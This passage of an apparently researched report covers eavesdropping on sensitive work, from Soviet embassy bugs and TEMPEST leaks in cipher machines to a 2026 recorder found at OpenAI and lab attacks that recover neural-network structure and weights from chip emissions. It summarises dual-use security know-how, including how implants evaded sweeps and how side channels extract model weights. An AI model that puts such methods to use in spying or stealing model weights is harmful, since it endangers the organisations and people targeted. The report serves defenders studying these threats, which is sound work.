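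Case reports leave out the devices that nobody found. Hyde thought that the Soviets had succeeded "doubtless in many more instances of which we remain ignorant". If the KGB did leave some bugs for the Americans to discover, the known devices may also be worse than the undiscovered ones. The reports also give a biased picture of how long bugs worked, because they cover only bugs that were found, and the best-hidden ones may have run until the building closed.

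Governments also choose what to reveal and when. The United States kept the Great Seal bug secret for eight years and revealed it when it needed a response to the U-2 affair. The FBI released its technical report on the device only in 2019. In 1987, during the dispute over the Moscow building, Soviet officials showed the press bugs they said they had found in the walls of their own new embassy in Washington. Governments have more reason to publicize an opponent's bugs than their own. The Australian operation became public only because one of the people who carried it out objected.

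Very little is public about what any of these devices picked up. The CIA's *Compromise of the Great Seal* says it is hard to determine what the bug in the seal gave away. In 1947 Secretary of State George Marshall used the library at Spaso House as a temporary office during a conference of foreign ministers. If the Thing or a predecessor was working at the time, the Soviets may have heard American positions as Marshall worked them out, but no Soviet transcript has appeared to show whether they did. Nobody has published the Dili transcripts either, so outsiders cannot tell how much the recordings changed the terms of the treaty.

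## Case reports of cipher machines and typewriters that gave away their text

A microphone in a wall picks up only speech. Governments write and encrypt their most sensitive messages, so a spy who wants those has to break the cipher or get the text before it is encrypted. Declassified US histories describe cipher machines that leaked their text through stray electrical signals and typewriters in which Soviet technicians hid implants to capture it.

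### A spike across the laboratory

During the Second World War the US Army and Navy encrypted much of their secret teletype traffic with a Bell Telephone device called the 131-B2. A teletype turns each character into five on-or-off pulses. The 131-B2 mixed these with five more pulses, usually from a paper tape of random characters. As long as operators never reused a tape, nobody without a copy could decipher the message mathematically.

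In 1943 a researcher at Bell Labs was testing a cipher machine. Each time the machine advanced by a character, a spike appeared on an oscilloscope (a screen that displays electrical signals) in a distant part of the laboratory. NSA's *TEMPEST*, a 1972 article from the agency's in-house journal, recounts that the researcher could read the message from the spikes. Crypto Museum's *TEMPEST*, a page from an online museum of cipher equipment, explains that five relays, or electrically operated switches, handled the five pulses of each character. They did not all switch at the same instant, so the signal showed what each relay had done. The researcher could read the message without breaking the cipher because the machine had to handle the plain text to encrypt it, and the text leaked at that point.

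Bell reported the spikes to the Army's Signal Corps. According to Boak (1973), who lectured to NSA staff on the history of communications security, officers there allegedly dismissed them as "a dubious and esoteric laboratory phenomenon" and asked for proof. Bell's engineers set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, across the street from a Signal Corps cipher center and about 80 feet (24 meters) away. They recorded signals for about an hour, and three or four hours later they had about 75 percent of the text that the center had been processing.

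The engineers probably knew the machine better than a foreign spy would, and NSA notes that analysts have rarely matched their speed. Otherwise the test was realistic, since the target was a working cipher center and the engineers were across a Manhattan street from it.

### Shielding, filtering and masking

Within about six months Bell Labs found that the signals escaped in three ways. The machine sent radio waves through the air, it put stray currents on power and signal lines, and its relays created magnetic fields that faded within about 30 feet. The engineers proposed shielding the machine with metal, filtering the lines, and masking the signals with electrical noise.

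Shielding, filtering and masking the emissions were all hard to do well. The emissions ranged from almost zero frequency up to the gigahertz range, and five copies of the same machine could each radiate differently. A single machine's emissions also changed from day to day with humidity and wear. A shield or filter had to work across the whole range, and a filter on a signal line also had to let the encrypted message out while blocking faint traces of the unencrypted text. Masking noise could spoil nearby television pictures or interrupt aircraft beacons.

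Bell built a modified machine, the 131-A1, with shielding and filters. Its enclosure trapped heat and made it awkward to operate and repair, and the Army would have had to send every machine back for rebuilding. The Signal Corps turned it down and instead told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across around their communications centers. That zone extended only 50 feet from its center, so the engineers on Varick Street would have been outside it.

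### Forgotten and rediscovered

After the war most of the people who knew about the problem went back to civilian life, and the files were scattered or destroyed. In 1951 the CIA, experimenting with the same 131-B2, read plain text about a quarter of a mile down the signal line. Filters on the lines worked fairly well against that leak, but the machine still gave off radio waves. A new policy required US signals-intelligence sites to control 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teletypes at once so that their signals would blur together, or get a waiver. NSA admits that the 200-foot figure was arbitrary, chosen because it was the largest zone that most sites could manage.

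Engineers then tested the other American cipher machines, and all of them radiated. In machines that encrypted with rotating wheels, the voltage on the power line varied with the number of wheels moving. The engineers modified teletypes so that all the relays switched together and produced one spike instead of five, but the size of the spike still depended on the character, and analysts could read the characters quickly.

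Sound could also give away the text. A sheet of paper between a keyboard and a microphone usually blocked enough sound to defeat an eavesdropper, so the microphone generally had to be in the same room, but it could be an ordinary telephone. Boak describes a test in which NSA put a cipher machine's keyboard a few feet from a telephone handset at Fort Meade and recorded it from another handset about 25 miles away. Each key had its own recognizable sound. Acoustic tiles made the attack easier by removing echoes. NSA also found that the kind of microphone planted to pick up conversation could record cipher machines well enough, and searchers had found such microphones in Prague, Budapest, Warsaw and Moscow. A room bug may therefore have revealed the text of encrypted telegrams as well as conversations.

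The best remedy came from the US Naval Research Laboratory in late 1956. Its engineers ran the critical circuits at one or two volts instead of 60 or 120. Signals that could in theory be read half a mile away became undetectable beyond 20 feet, a reduction of at least 42 dB in open space. But communications staff feared that low voltages would make their links unreliable, so NSA made the feature optional on several machines, and almost all sites installed those machines without full protection.

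The Flexowriter, an automatic typewriter, leaked more than any of the cipher machines. Around 1960, US intelligence agencies were considering standard terminals modeled on it. Field tests showed that an eavesdropper could typically read a Flexowriter from more than 1,000 feet away and sometimes from 3,200 feet, even amid heavy electrical noise. A government committee restricted the machines' use. Most users could not afford the fixes, so they either gave the machines up, as the CIA did, or kept using them under waivers.

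### What the Soviet Union knew

NSA's evidence that Soviet engineers knew teletypes could leak their text through radio emissions is circumstantial. In 1954 the Soviet Union published limits on radio interference that were much stricter for teletypes than for industrial motors and medical heating machines, although teletypes emitted less interference. A wish to protect radio reception would not obviously explain the stricter limits.

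In 1962 an American officer in Japan was checking the area around a small cipher center when he noticed an antenna hidden under the eaves of a carport at a hospital about 100 feet away. The Japanese government controlled the hospital, and the antenna's wires ran through the wall. The antenna was gone the next day. On the hospital roof, one television antenna pointed at the cipher center while all the others pointed toward Tokyo. Somebody was probably trying to pick up the center's emissions, but nothing in the account shows who.

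The third clue came in 1964, when searchers at the US embassy in Moscow found more than 40 microphones. They also found a large metal grid buried in the concrete ceiling above the State Department's communications area, with a wire leading away from it, and another wire that ended in a mesh of hair-thin strands. By then the embassy had two metal-lined rooms for its cipher equipment, among the first that NSA had persuaded other agencies to buy. NSA reported that, in its best judgment, American cipher operations there had been safe.

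Easter (2021) concludes in *The impact of 'Tempest' on Anglo-American communications security and intelligence, 1943–1970* that the Soviet Union exploited emissions from cipher machines in Western embassies in Moscow and read their diplomatic traffic. Boak, writing a few years after the period Easter studied, was more cautious. He thought that a few US installations, "but very few of them", were probably under attack, and that any success was fragmentary, costly and risky. Both can be right, because Moscow was where a hostile service could work next door to its targets for years. Boak also expected the threat to grow as receivers, recorders and computers improved.

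### The French embassy in London

Kuhn and Anderson retell the best-known case of one government reading another's traffic in this way, which comes from *Spycatcher*, a memoir by Peter Wright, a former scientist at the British security service MI5. Around 1960 Britain wanted to join the European Economic Community, and the prime minister feared that the French president, Charles de Gaulle, would block it. British intelligence tried to break the French diplomatic cipher and failed. Wright and an assistant, Tony Sale, then noticed a faint second signal in the encrypted traffic. They built equipment to extract it and found that it was the plain text, which had leaked through the cipher machine onto the line.

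NSA worried that its own machines could leak in the same way, because anyone who can receive an encrypted transmission can study it at leisure, far from the building it came from. As of 1973, Boak knew of no proven case of this happening to American traffic.

Crypto Museum calls the British operation STOCKADE and says that MI5 and GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, could read traffic to and from the French embassy in London from 1960 to 1963. Wright's memoir needs some caution because he left MI5 in 1976 bitter about what he saw as Soviet infiltration of the British services. The physics is sound, though, and Easter finds that leaking machines became an important source of intelligence on NATO allies for both Britain and the United States. The intelligence did not get Britain into the European Economic Community, because de Gaulle vetoed its entry in January 1963.

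### Project GUNMAN

In January 1983 the French found a bug inside a teleprinter at their Moscow embassy, according to Crypto Museum's *IBM Selectric Bug*, which cites a Russian news article. Maneki (2012), in *Learning from the Enemy*, a history from NSA's Center for Cryptologic History, does not name the ally that found the bug and says only that NSA learned of it in August 1983 and that it was not in a typewriter. The analysts NSA sent to examine it found that someone without technical training could install it quickly, that it worked by radio under remote control, and that ordinary searches would miss it. Because making its parts required a large modern industry, they assumed there were more.

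NSA decided to remove almost everything at the US embassy in Moscow that plugged into a wall socket and search it in the United States, where its technicians could work more thoroughly and out of the Soviets' sight. The KGB also had a history of poisoning or otherwise injuring foreign technicians who looked for bugs. President Reagan approved the plan, Project GUNMAN, in February 1984. Ambassador Arthur Hartman learned of it from a handwritten note and told the staff that they were getting a communications upgrade.

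The replacement equipment had to reach the embassy without being tampered with, so NSA staff X-rayed each item, took it apart, recorded anything unusual for later comparison and sealed it in a plastic bag that Soviet technicians could not copy. Even the staples in the burlap around the crates had microscopic markings. The shipment left in May 1984. After the first day of deliveries the Soviets switched off the embassy's elevator, supposedly for maintenance, and the Americans carried most of the equipment by hand, ten tons in and eleven tons out. The NSA could find only 50 of the 250 typewriters it needed, so it replaced the ones in the most sensitive offices.

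At Fort Meade, about 25 people searched the old equipment, starting with the cipher machines, where many of them expected to find a bug. The head of the project offered $5,000 to whoever found one. On the evening of July 23, 1984, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter. He X-rayed the whole machine and saw electronic circuits around the keyboard. The next morning his colleagues argued about whether this was a bug, since some typewriters had a memory that could explain the circuits. They decided it probably was a bug, because so many of the circuits were inside a metal bar that ran the length of the machine.

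Six of the 44 typewriters that NSA had brought back contained implants. Inspectors then found seven more bugged typewriters in the Moscow embassy and three in the Leningrad consulate, for a total of 16. The first had been shipped to Moscow in October 1976, and the last arrived in January 1984, a year after the French discovery.

### How the implant read the typing

Most typewriters of the time had a separate metal arm for each character. The Selectric had a single ball with all the characters on its surface, capitals on one half and lower case on the other. To print a character, the machine tilted and turned the ball until the right one faced the paper. Pressing a key pushed forward some combination of six metal parts, which set the tilt and the turn. Each character therefore had its own pattern of moved and unmoved parts, set before the ball touched the paper.

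Soviet technicians replaced the last six moving parts in this chain with nonmagnetic metal copies, each with a strong magnet in its tip. They also replaced the aluminum bar in front of them with a hollow one that held six magnetic sensors and the circuits. Aluminum does not block a steady magnetic field, so the sensors could detect the magnets through the bar. The bar looked like one solid piece to the naked eye. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could fit the implant in half an hour.

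The circuits reduced the six-part code to four bits per character and stored up to eight characters. When the store was full, a low-power transmitter sent its contents to a nearby listening post by radio in the 30, 60 or 90 megahertz band. A typist striking five keys a second would produce about 20 bits a second, so the transmitter would send a 32-bit burst about every second and a half. That is less than half the speed of the channel that Kuhn and Anderson created with a monitor, but it is fast enough to keep up with the typing.

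Four bits allow only 16 codes, while a Selectric II had 44 character keys, so some characters must have shared a code. Maneki does not explain the coding in detail, but Crypto Museum guesses that the most common letters had their own codes and the rarer ones were grouped. NSA analysts worked out that the listeners could have used probability to recover the text, since in English some letters are far more likely than others to follow the preceding ones. The implant also missed the shift key, the space bar and the hyphen, because none of them moved the six parts. Even if every letter and digit had been identified correctly, "Report 12-B to Paris" would have come out as "report12btoparis", which is still readable.

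The first press reports, in 1985, got the mechanism wrong. Discover magazine quoted an expert who thought the implant used a microphone to time the sounds of the typewriter's ball. An NSA engineer who had helped take the implant apart said it used neither sound nor timing.

### Why the searches missed it

American inspection teams had checked the embassy repeatedly while the implants were in use. Much of their equipment dated from the 1950s, and the bursts were too short for an old spectrum analyzer, which displays radio signals by frequency, to register. The KGB had also chosen transmission frequencies right beside those of strong television signals, and it could switch the implants off by remote control while inspectors were at work. Maneki thinks a newer analyzer might have caught a burst, but only if the typewriter was in use and the searcher had tuned to the right band.

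The inspectors also had a nonlinear junction detector. It beams a radio signal at an object and detects multiples of that frequency, which electronic components send back even without power. The implant had filters to suppress those multiples, so its designers must have known that the Americans used such detectors.

In 1978 a technician X-rayed typewriters in the embassy, but only the motor and the parts that supplied power, wrongly assuming that any bug would use mains power. The implants of that period ran on batteries. In the same year searchers found an antenna in an embassy chimney and never worked out what it was for. Crypto Museum reports that it was the right size for 60 and 90 megahertz and suspects that it relayed the weak signals of the early implants.

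The typewriters went to Moscow unprotected, by ordinary freight with the office furniture, while cipher equipment traveled with couriers. The Soviet intelligence service most likely altered the typewriters while customs officials had them. Crypto Museum adds that the KGB could have identified the machines meant for secret work by looking for those the Americans had modified against compromising emanations.

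The damage is unknown. The FBI tried to find out who had used the 16 typewriters and where, but the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years. Soviet embassies took far more care. Their staff were not allowed to use electric typewriters for classified work, and their manual typewriters came by diplomatic pouch and were kept in sealed containers when not in use.

### From typewriters to modern machines

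The 131-B2 and the Selectric were unusually easy targets. Each handled one character at a time and produced a separate physical event for each one. Anyone could learn which event stood for which character by taking a machine apart. An eavesdropper then only had to distinguish a few dozen patterns, a few times a second.

The processors in an AI server switch billions of times a second at around one volt, with huge numbers of circuits working at once, so nobody across the street will see a spike for each letter. The low voltages that communications staff resisted in the 1950s are now normal. The Varick Street result is therefore a poor guide to how far away a spy could read a modern computer.

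A spy can still read some modern signals. If a signal repeats, as a still screen's does, the spy can average the repetitions. Kuhn and Anderson point out that knowing a signal's structure also helps, for instance when a processor runs a known encryption program. In 1985 the Dutch researcher Wim van Eck read a screen from a distance with home-built equipment, and laboratories have since extended such attacks to chips. Cables, screens and keyboards are therefore the closest modern equivalents of the 131-B2.

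GUNMAN applies more directly to modern equipment because the implant did not depend on accidental emissions from the machine. A modern keyboard also turns each keystroke into a known code before encryption, so a sensor there would work as a keylogger.

An implant of this kind may be harder to find today. The Selectric II was mostly mechanical, so a row of circuits inside a metal bar stood out on an X-ray. Modern keyboards and laptops are full of chips, and many contain a radio. NSA's method of comparing an X-ray of each item with one of an untouched unit still works, but only if a company has a trustworthy sample of each model.

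The Soviets knew the typewriters were going to the embassy and had access to them while they cleared customs. An AI developer in San Francisco can reduce this risk for keyboards by buying them over the counter from a shop picked at random. It cannot buy racks of servers that way, so those are the equipment most exposed to this kind of tampering.

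## The recorder found at OpenAI and what AI companies do about bugs

The Soviet technicians who altered American typewriters needed access to the shipments and a listening post near the embassy. Someone who already works in the target building needs much less. The recorder that OpenAI staff found behind a television in September 2026 may be a recent example. The engineer whose arrest the US government announced on October 13 has pleaded not guilty, and a judge has set the trial for January 20, 2027.

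### The recorder and the evidence against the engineer

The recorder's existence is the best-established part of the story, since OpenAI confirmed finding it and the Department of Justice published a photograph. Someone had wrapped the device in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of the television. OpenAI concluded that the person plugged it in around Monday, September 28, two days before the discovery. According to the criminal complaint, meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans, technical progress and the company's dealings with governments.

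The evidence that ties the engineer to the device is circumstantial. The room had no camera when someone installed the recorder, so prosecutors have no footage of the installation, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). They rely on footage from cameras elsewhere in the building and from one that OpenAI added to the room after the discovery, and on records of what the engineer looked up. The FBI also points to queries made through a family member's account, according to Gioino's *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (2026).

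| What prosecutors allege | What it shows on its own |
|---|---|
| The engineer appeared near the room about six times in September, with no authority to enter it | Little, since people walk past rooms they don't use |
| The engineer used a productivity tool to look up building addresses, meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars | Little, since employees look up rooms in order to book them |
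| On October 5 the new camera recorded the engineer entering the room and checking behind the television | More, because few people have a reason to look there |
| The same day the engineer left a bag in another room, and security staff found a similar recorder in it with the engineer's wallet and identification | A good deal, if the two devices really match |
| Someone used the family member's chatbot account to research how to build such a recorder | A good deal, if prosecutors can show who was typing |

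The allegations are stronger together than apart, and the defense has yet to answer them in front of a jury.

OpenAI said its own models helped it understand the device and where it came from, and identify "a specific employee" as the person who planted it. The court has not yet ruled on whether that employee planted the device. OpenAI hasn't explained what the models did. They may have recognized components or searched access records, but an ordinary corporate investigation could also have found all the evidence in the table. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the defense wants to use Claude, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, to review the evidence, and that prosecutors are contesting this.

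### A charge about recording

The engineer faces one count of using, or endeavoring to use, a device to intercept spoken communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. The charge covers attempts, so a conviction would not by itself establish that the device recorded anything. Prosecutors have not charged the engineer with espionage or with stealing trade secrets.

Officials have claimed more in public than in the charge. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, said the recorder was there to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, and the US attorney for the district spoke of people "who seek to steal our technology". The complaint doesn't describe what the engineer meant to do with any recordings.

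The suspicion of spying for a state comes mainly from the bail dispute. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which relays reporting by Wired, describes the government's filing. Prosecutors alleged that a member of a foreign royal family had been in frequent contact with the engineer through 2025 and 2026 and was recruiting them to work on an AI project in that country. The country's consulate had also offered to help pay for bail, and the engineer had a one-way ticket there for October 12, three days after the arrest. On October 19 Judge Alex Tse ordered the engineer held as a flight risk.

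All of this is consistent with espionage, but also with an engineer about to take a well-paid job in their home country. Governments that want an AI industry recruit openly, and someone who had worked at OpenAI for 15 months would bring useful knowledge to a new employer without recording anyone. If the recorder was the engineer's, though, it could have added what executives said in meetings the engineer was not invited to.

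In November the defense again asked the court to release the engineer. Its motion, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that the engineer was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly presumed their investigation was complete. On November 24 Judge Tse granted release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. Tse said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The judge was deciding whether the engineer would return for trial, and the remark leaves room for later evidence, but it does mean that as of late November the government had not shown the court that there was a foreign intelligence operation.

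### What is still unknown

Nobody outside the investigation knows whether the device captured any speech. It was in place for about two days. OpenAI held its developer conference in the city on one of those days, September 29, so the executives may have used the room less than usual. Twenty hours of audio at ordinary MP3 quality takes up a little over a gigabyte, which fits on a cheap memory card, so storage would not have been an obstacle. The device's contents were encrypted, and neither OpenAI nor the government has announced that it can read them.

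It is also unclear whether any audio left the building. If the device only stored sound, OpenAI has the recordings and the listener has nothing. The alleged visit on October 5 fits that possibility, since somebody already receiving the audio would have less reason to return. The chatbot queries suggest otherwise. According to The Jerusalem Post, they included questions about listening live and controlling the recorder through a web browser, as well as recovering recordings from a removed memory card. Whoever asked may never have got live listening or browser control to work, but if either did, the device must have used a radio link or the office network, and OpenAI could look for traces of both.

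OpenAI said it had no indications that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Its statement does not mention conversations, which a microphone in a meeting room could record.

The public record doesn't identify who the recordings were meant for. Possible customers include a foreign government, a competitor, an investor or a journalist, and an employee may also want to know for private reasons what the bosses are planning. A person working for an intelligence service calls for a different level of protection afterwards than a person acting alone. If an intelligence service was involved, OpenAI would have to consider that there may be other, better hidden devices and other people involved.

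OpenAI also hasn't explained how its staff noticed the recorder. They may have found it in a planned sweep, or a technician may have gone to fix the television. The difference matters to anyone drawing lessons about sweeps. If a company sweeps a room every 30 days and a spy plants a device at a random time between sweeps, the chance that the next sweep falls within two days is 2/30, or about 7 percent. With weekly sweeps it is 29 percent. So unless OpenAI sweeps its executive rooms every few days, finding the recorder this quickly took some luck or an alert employee.

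### What the case adds to the older ones

If the allegations are true, the operation required no break-in or exotic technology. OpenAI called the device "sophisticated", but by the prosecution's account an engineer could research it with a chatbot, and it was hidden in toilet paper. Both descriptions may be fair, because encryption and live listening would have been advanced features for a private bug not long ago. The kind of technical skill a state laboratory needed to build the Great Seal bug is no longer the main barrier to bugging a room.

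One case can't show how often this happens. It came to light because somebody found the device, and bugs found within two days are probably the worst hidden. A professional service would be unlikely to use toilet paper, or to send its agent back to a room where the device had already disappeared. The case is therefore good evidence that an insider can plant a bug at a leading AI company, but it reveals little about what a capable state would do there. Other companies that have found no bugs may have had none, or may have missed them.

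The alleged preparation also matters to defenders. Looking up rooms, capacities and calendars is harmless in itself, but it is how an insider would find out where important meetings take place and when the room is empty. If any employee can search the company calendar, they can learn much the same information as the labeled blueprints revealed in Moscow, and the calendar is kept up to date.

### Sweeps and rules about talk

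AI companies publish little about how they protect their offices from listening devices. Anthropic has been the most explicit. The October 2024 and March 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safety and security measures to its models' abilities, included a commitment to regular bug sweeps. This is unusual for a private company, since mostly governments do such sweeps. But "regular" can mean weekly or yearly. With monthly sweeps, a device planted at a random time works for 15 days on average before anyone looks for it, and longer if the sweep misses it. Anthropic also writes the policy itself and can revise it, so outsiders can't hold the company to a schedule.

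A device that only records sends nothing out. A sweep team's radio receiver, like the one that led the Americans to the Great Seal bug, would pick up little or nothing, but a person who looked behind the television would find the device at once. Against such devices, a facilities worker who spends five minutes a day checking sockets, screens and the undersides of tables may be more useful than a specialist who comes four times a year. A company can also remove some hiding places, for example by blocking unused USB ports on meeting-room equipment or covering them with seals that show tampering.

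OpenAI's known measures mostly govern people. The Financial Times reported one of them in July 2025, the rule about who could discuss the o1 model in shared office space. Such a rule helps prevent colleagues and visitors from overhearing, but it does nothing against a recorder in the room where the cleared people meet. It may even help the person who planted the recorder, because it moves the most sensitive conversations into a few rooms, and anyone who can identify those rooms knows where to put a microphone.

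The rule is still worth keeping, because protecting five rooms well is much easier than protecting a whole building, as long as the company then does protect them. Judging by the complaint, OpenAI had only partly done so. The executive room had a list of people who could use it but no camera inside, and the October 5 footage suggests that somebody off the list could walk in. A lock that recorded each entry would have given investigators a short list of names on the first day. It would not have stopped an executive, an assistant or a cleaner with legitimate access, so the physical checks would still be necessary.

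Companies have reasons to be wary of going much further. If cameras in executive meeting rooms capture sound or the whiteboard, they record the conversations the company wants to protect, and an attacker could take over a camera connected to the network. A camera that covers only the door avoids most of these problems. Bag searches are harder to justify to staff. Security personnel opened the bag that held the second recorder because its owner had left it unattended. Guards doing routine searches at the entrance would have to tell a recorder from the phones, earbuds and development boards that engineers carry to work every day.

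## Laboratory experiments that read screens and chips from their emissions

Cameras and bag searches can't stop signals that leave a building without anyone carrying them out. Governments keep most of their research on such signals secret, so the public evidence about modern equipment comes largely from civilian laboratories. Researchers there began with computer screens and have since moved on to the chips that run AI models.

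### A screen on someone else's television

In January 1983 the research laboratory of the Dutch post and telephone company began testing whether an outsider could read a computer screen from the radio interference it caused. Wim van Eck (1985), in *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units*, reported that an outsider could do this with an ordinary black-and-white television.

The method worked because televisions and computer screens of the time both drew their pictures with an electron beam that swept across the glass line by line, from top to bottom. In a computer terminal, a voltage switched the beam on and off as it swept, lighting the bright dots one after another. The terminal amplified this voltage to several hundred volts, which usually made it the machine's strongest source of radio noise. Sharp pulses produce copies of a signal at many higher frequencies, and van Eck found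 that each copy closely resembled a television broadcast. A television tuned to one of them showed the text without any decoding.

The intercepted signal lacked only the pulses that a television station sends to mark the start of each line and each picture, so the image drifted across the screen. A $15 add-on supplied the pulses, and van Eck thought any electronics amateur could design and build one within a few days.

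Van Eck got a clear picture from about 50 meters away when the terminal had a plastic case, and from about 10 meters when it had a metal one. All the terminals met the interference limits regulators were then proposing. Van Eck estimated by extrapolation that a better antenna and a better choice of frequency would extend the range to about 1 kilometer for plastic cases and 200 meters for metal ones.

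Receivers outside the laboratory also picked up screen emissions. In February 1985 van Eck and the BBC drove a van with a 10-meter mast around London and picked up images from screens inside buildings. They worked in daylight with many people watching, and nobody asked what they were doing. The Dutch radio authority had also received complaints from people whose televisions were showing data from a nearby travel agency.

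Van Eck tested whether putting many terminals in one room would protect them by blurring their signals together. American signals-intelligence sites had relied on the same idea when they ran ten teletypes at once. It didn't work for screens, because even terminals of the same model radiated most strongly at different frequencies, and a spy could tune to just one. Shielding worked better but could double or triple the price of a terminal. Van Eck proposed a cheaper defense, costing about $20 per terminal, that would draw the lines of the picture in a secret, changing order so that a spy's television would show only a jumble.

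### Flat panels and digital cables

Kuhn and Anderson looked for defenses in software. Much of a screen's readable radio signal comes from abrupt changes in the video voltage, such as those at the edge between a black letter and a white background. Drawing letters with slightly blurred gray edges makes these changes gentler, which weakens the signal so that an eavesdropper can't read the text. The user barely notices the blur. These protective fonts cost almost nothing, whereas shielded computers in 1998 cost many times more than standard ones.

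Flat panels have no electron beam or high-voltage picture signal, but Kuhn could still read them from their emissions because the cable that carries the picture to the panel also radiates. He tested them in an ordinary unshielded office, with equipment of the kind a well-funded professional might own. In one of Kuhn's screen tests, averaging 256 repetitions of the picture produced clean text, while averaging 16 turned "the lazy dog" into "toe Iazg dsg". At 60 pictures a second, 256 repetitions take about four seconds.

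Emissions from modern digital cables are harder to read. HDMI, a common link between a computer and its monitor, sends the brightness of each color as a ten-bit code, so the strength of the leaked signal no longer follows the brightness of the picture. Smoothing the edges of letters is therefore a less dependable defense for HDMI. HDMI also sends each bit down two wires with opposite voltages. Their radio emissions would cancel if the wires matched perfectly, but the pulses on one wire lag slightly behind those on the other, so a small signal escapes.

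In *Deep-TEMPEST*, Fernández, Martínez and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to turn this signal back into a picture. They used a software-defined radio, a general-purpose receiver that leaves most of the processing to a computer. The radio sampled the signal at most 50 million times a second, while the cable carried about a billion bits a second for each color, so each sample blended tens of bits and no method could recover them all. The network learned what computer screens usually look like from about 3,500 pairs of screen images and leaked signals, most of them simulated, and then produced the most plausible picture for each new signal.

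Earlier software got 92 percent of the characters wrong. The neural network got 35 percent wrong after training on real recordings alone, and 30 percent after training on simulated signals first. With the simulated signals, it needed only a tenth of the real recordings to reach the same 35 percent. At a screen resolution it had not seen in training, the network got half the characters wrong, but a spy could train it for each common resolution because their number is limited.

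Fernández and colleagues wanted to improve the decoding, not test the range, so they put the antenna close to the cable. Their experiment doesn't show how well the method works through a wall.

Whether a 30 percent error rate is good enough depends on the text. A person can fill in the gaps in an English email. The network did badly on rare symbols such as τ and π, which are common in a machine-learning researcher's notes. Missing characters in a random password can't be guessed from context, and if errors are independent, the chance of reading a 12-character password correctly is about 1.4 percent.

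Knowing the target's equipment helps an eavesdropper. *Coordinated Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks for Voter–Ballot Linking* (2026), a study of Brazilian voting equipment, explains that an eavesdropper who can estimate a screen's pixel rate in advance has far fewer frequencies to search. If a company gives all its staff the same monitor, an eavesdropper can buy one and practice on it.

According to *Reflecthernet* (2026), experiments on the newer DisplayPort monitor cable, also in common use, have found emissions that vary with what is on the screen. The paper is mainly about overcoming the weakness of accidental signals. An attacker plants a small component that reflects a radio beam, as the Great Seal bug did, and uses it to copy traffic from a 100-megabit network cable. This gives a much better signal, but someone has to get the component into the building.

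In *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* (2006), Kuhn noted that there were few published cases of anyone gaining a practical benefit from compromising emanations. One commonly quoted case was the interception of field telephones during the First World War. As with hidden microphones, successful attacks may be missing from the public record. An AI developer's most exposed screens are probably those beside a wall shared with another tenant.

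### How a chip reveals the model it runs

A neural network computes its answer in layers, one after another. A layer's type and size determine how long the chip works on it and how much power the chip draws, so a recording of the chip's power use or radio noise shows a series of distinct blocks. An attacker who knows what each type of layer looks like in such a recording can work out the network's structure.

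Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018), in *CSI Neural Network*, recovered the number of layers and neurons and the weights of small networks from the emissions of microcontrollers, the simple chips found in many household devices. Maia and Xiao (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, put a $3 magnetic sensor on the power cable of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computing, and recovered the detailed structure of the network it was running.

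Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, attacked Google's Edge TPU, a small AI chip for phones and other devices. They removed the fan and heat sink and scanned the chip for the spot with the strongest signal. The attack assumes that the attacker can also run other models on the same chip, so the team tried the possible settings for the first layer, compared the radio signal of each with the target's, kept the best match and went on to the next layer. Each layer has 5,530 possible settings, and testing them takes about three hours. Across 18 image-processing models, the method was 99.91 percent accurate. In one of its few mistakes, it identified a layer of 965 nodes as having 963. The method did not recover any weights.

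Weights require a much finer measurement. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, took them from two small Nvidia GPUs built for devices such as drones and smart cameras. To compute a layer, a chip multiplies inputs by weights and adds each result to a running total:

s_new = s_old + w × x

Here x is an input that the attacker knows, w is the secret weight and s is the running total. When the new total overwrites the old one, some bits flip between 0 and 1, and each flip uses a little current. The attacker guesses a value for w, calculates how many bits would flip for each of several million inputs, and checks whether the measured signal rises and falls with the prediction. The correct value gives the best match, and the attacker can then calculate the new total and start on the next weight.

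The team had about 35,000 values to try for each 16-bit weight. They removed the heat sinks and placed a probe beside the chip. Collecting the recordings took ten days on the older GPU, which required up to 20 million of them, and one day on the newer one. Each weight then took five or six minutes of computing. They recovered weights from the first two layers of a real image-recognition network but did not extract the whole network. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, treats the result as evidence that closed-source commercial software does not prevent them.

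### Larger GPUs and language models

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) made this kind of attack faster and then tried it from a distance. They first attacked a small GPU running a two-layer test network. They measured its Tensor Cores, the specialized circuits that also do most of the computation in language models. Earlier attacks predicted the power use of one calculation at a time. This team predicted the combined power use of a group of calculations that share a weight, which reduced the number of recordings needed from millions to a few hundred thousand. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer, setting most of the inputs to zero to isolate one weight at a time.

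An attacker can't freely choose the inputs to a language model's first calculation, because the model has already converted each word into a fixed list of numbers. The result that leaks also depends on eight 16-bit weights at once, and those 128 bits are too many to guess. If the attacker could hold the other seven inputs constant, the problem would shrink to at most 44 bits, or about 18 trillion guesses per weight. Horvath and colleagues doubt that this is practical either, because holding those inputs constant might require something like a laser aimed at the chip.

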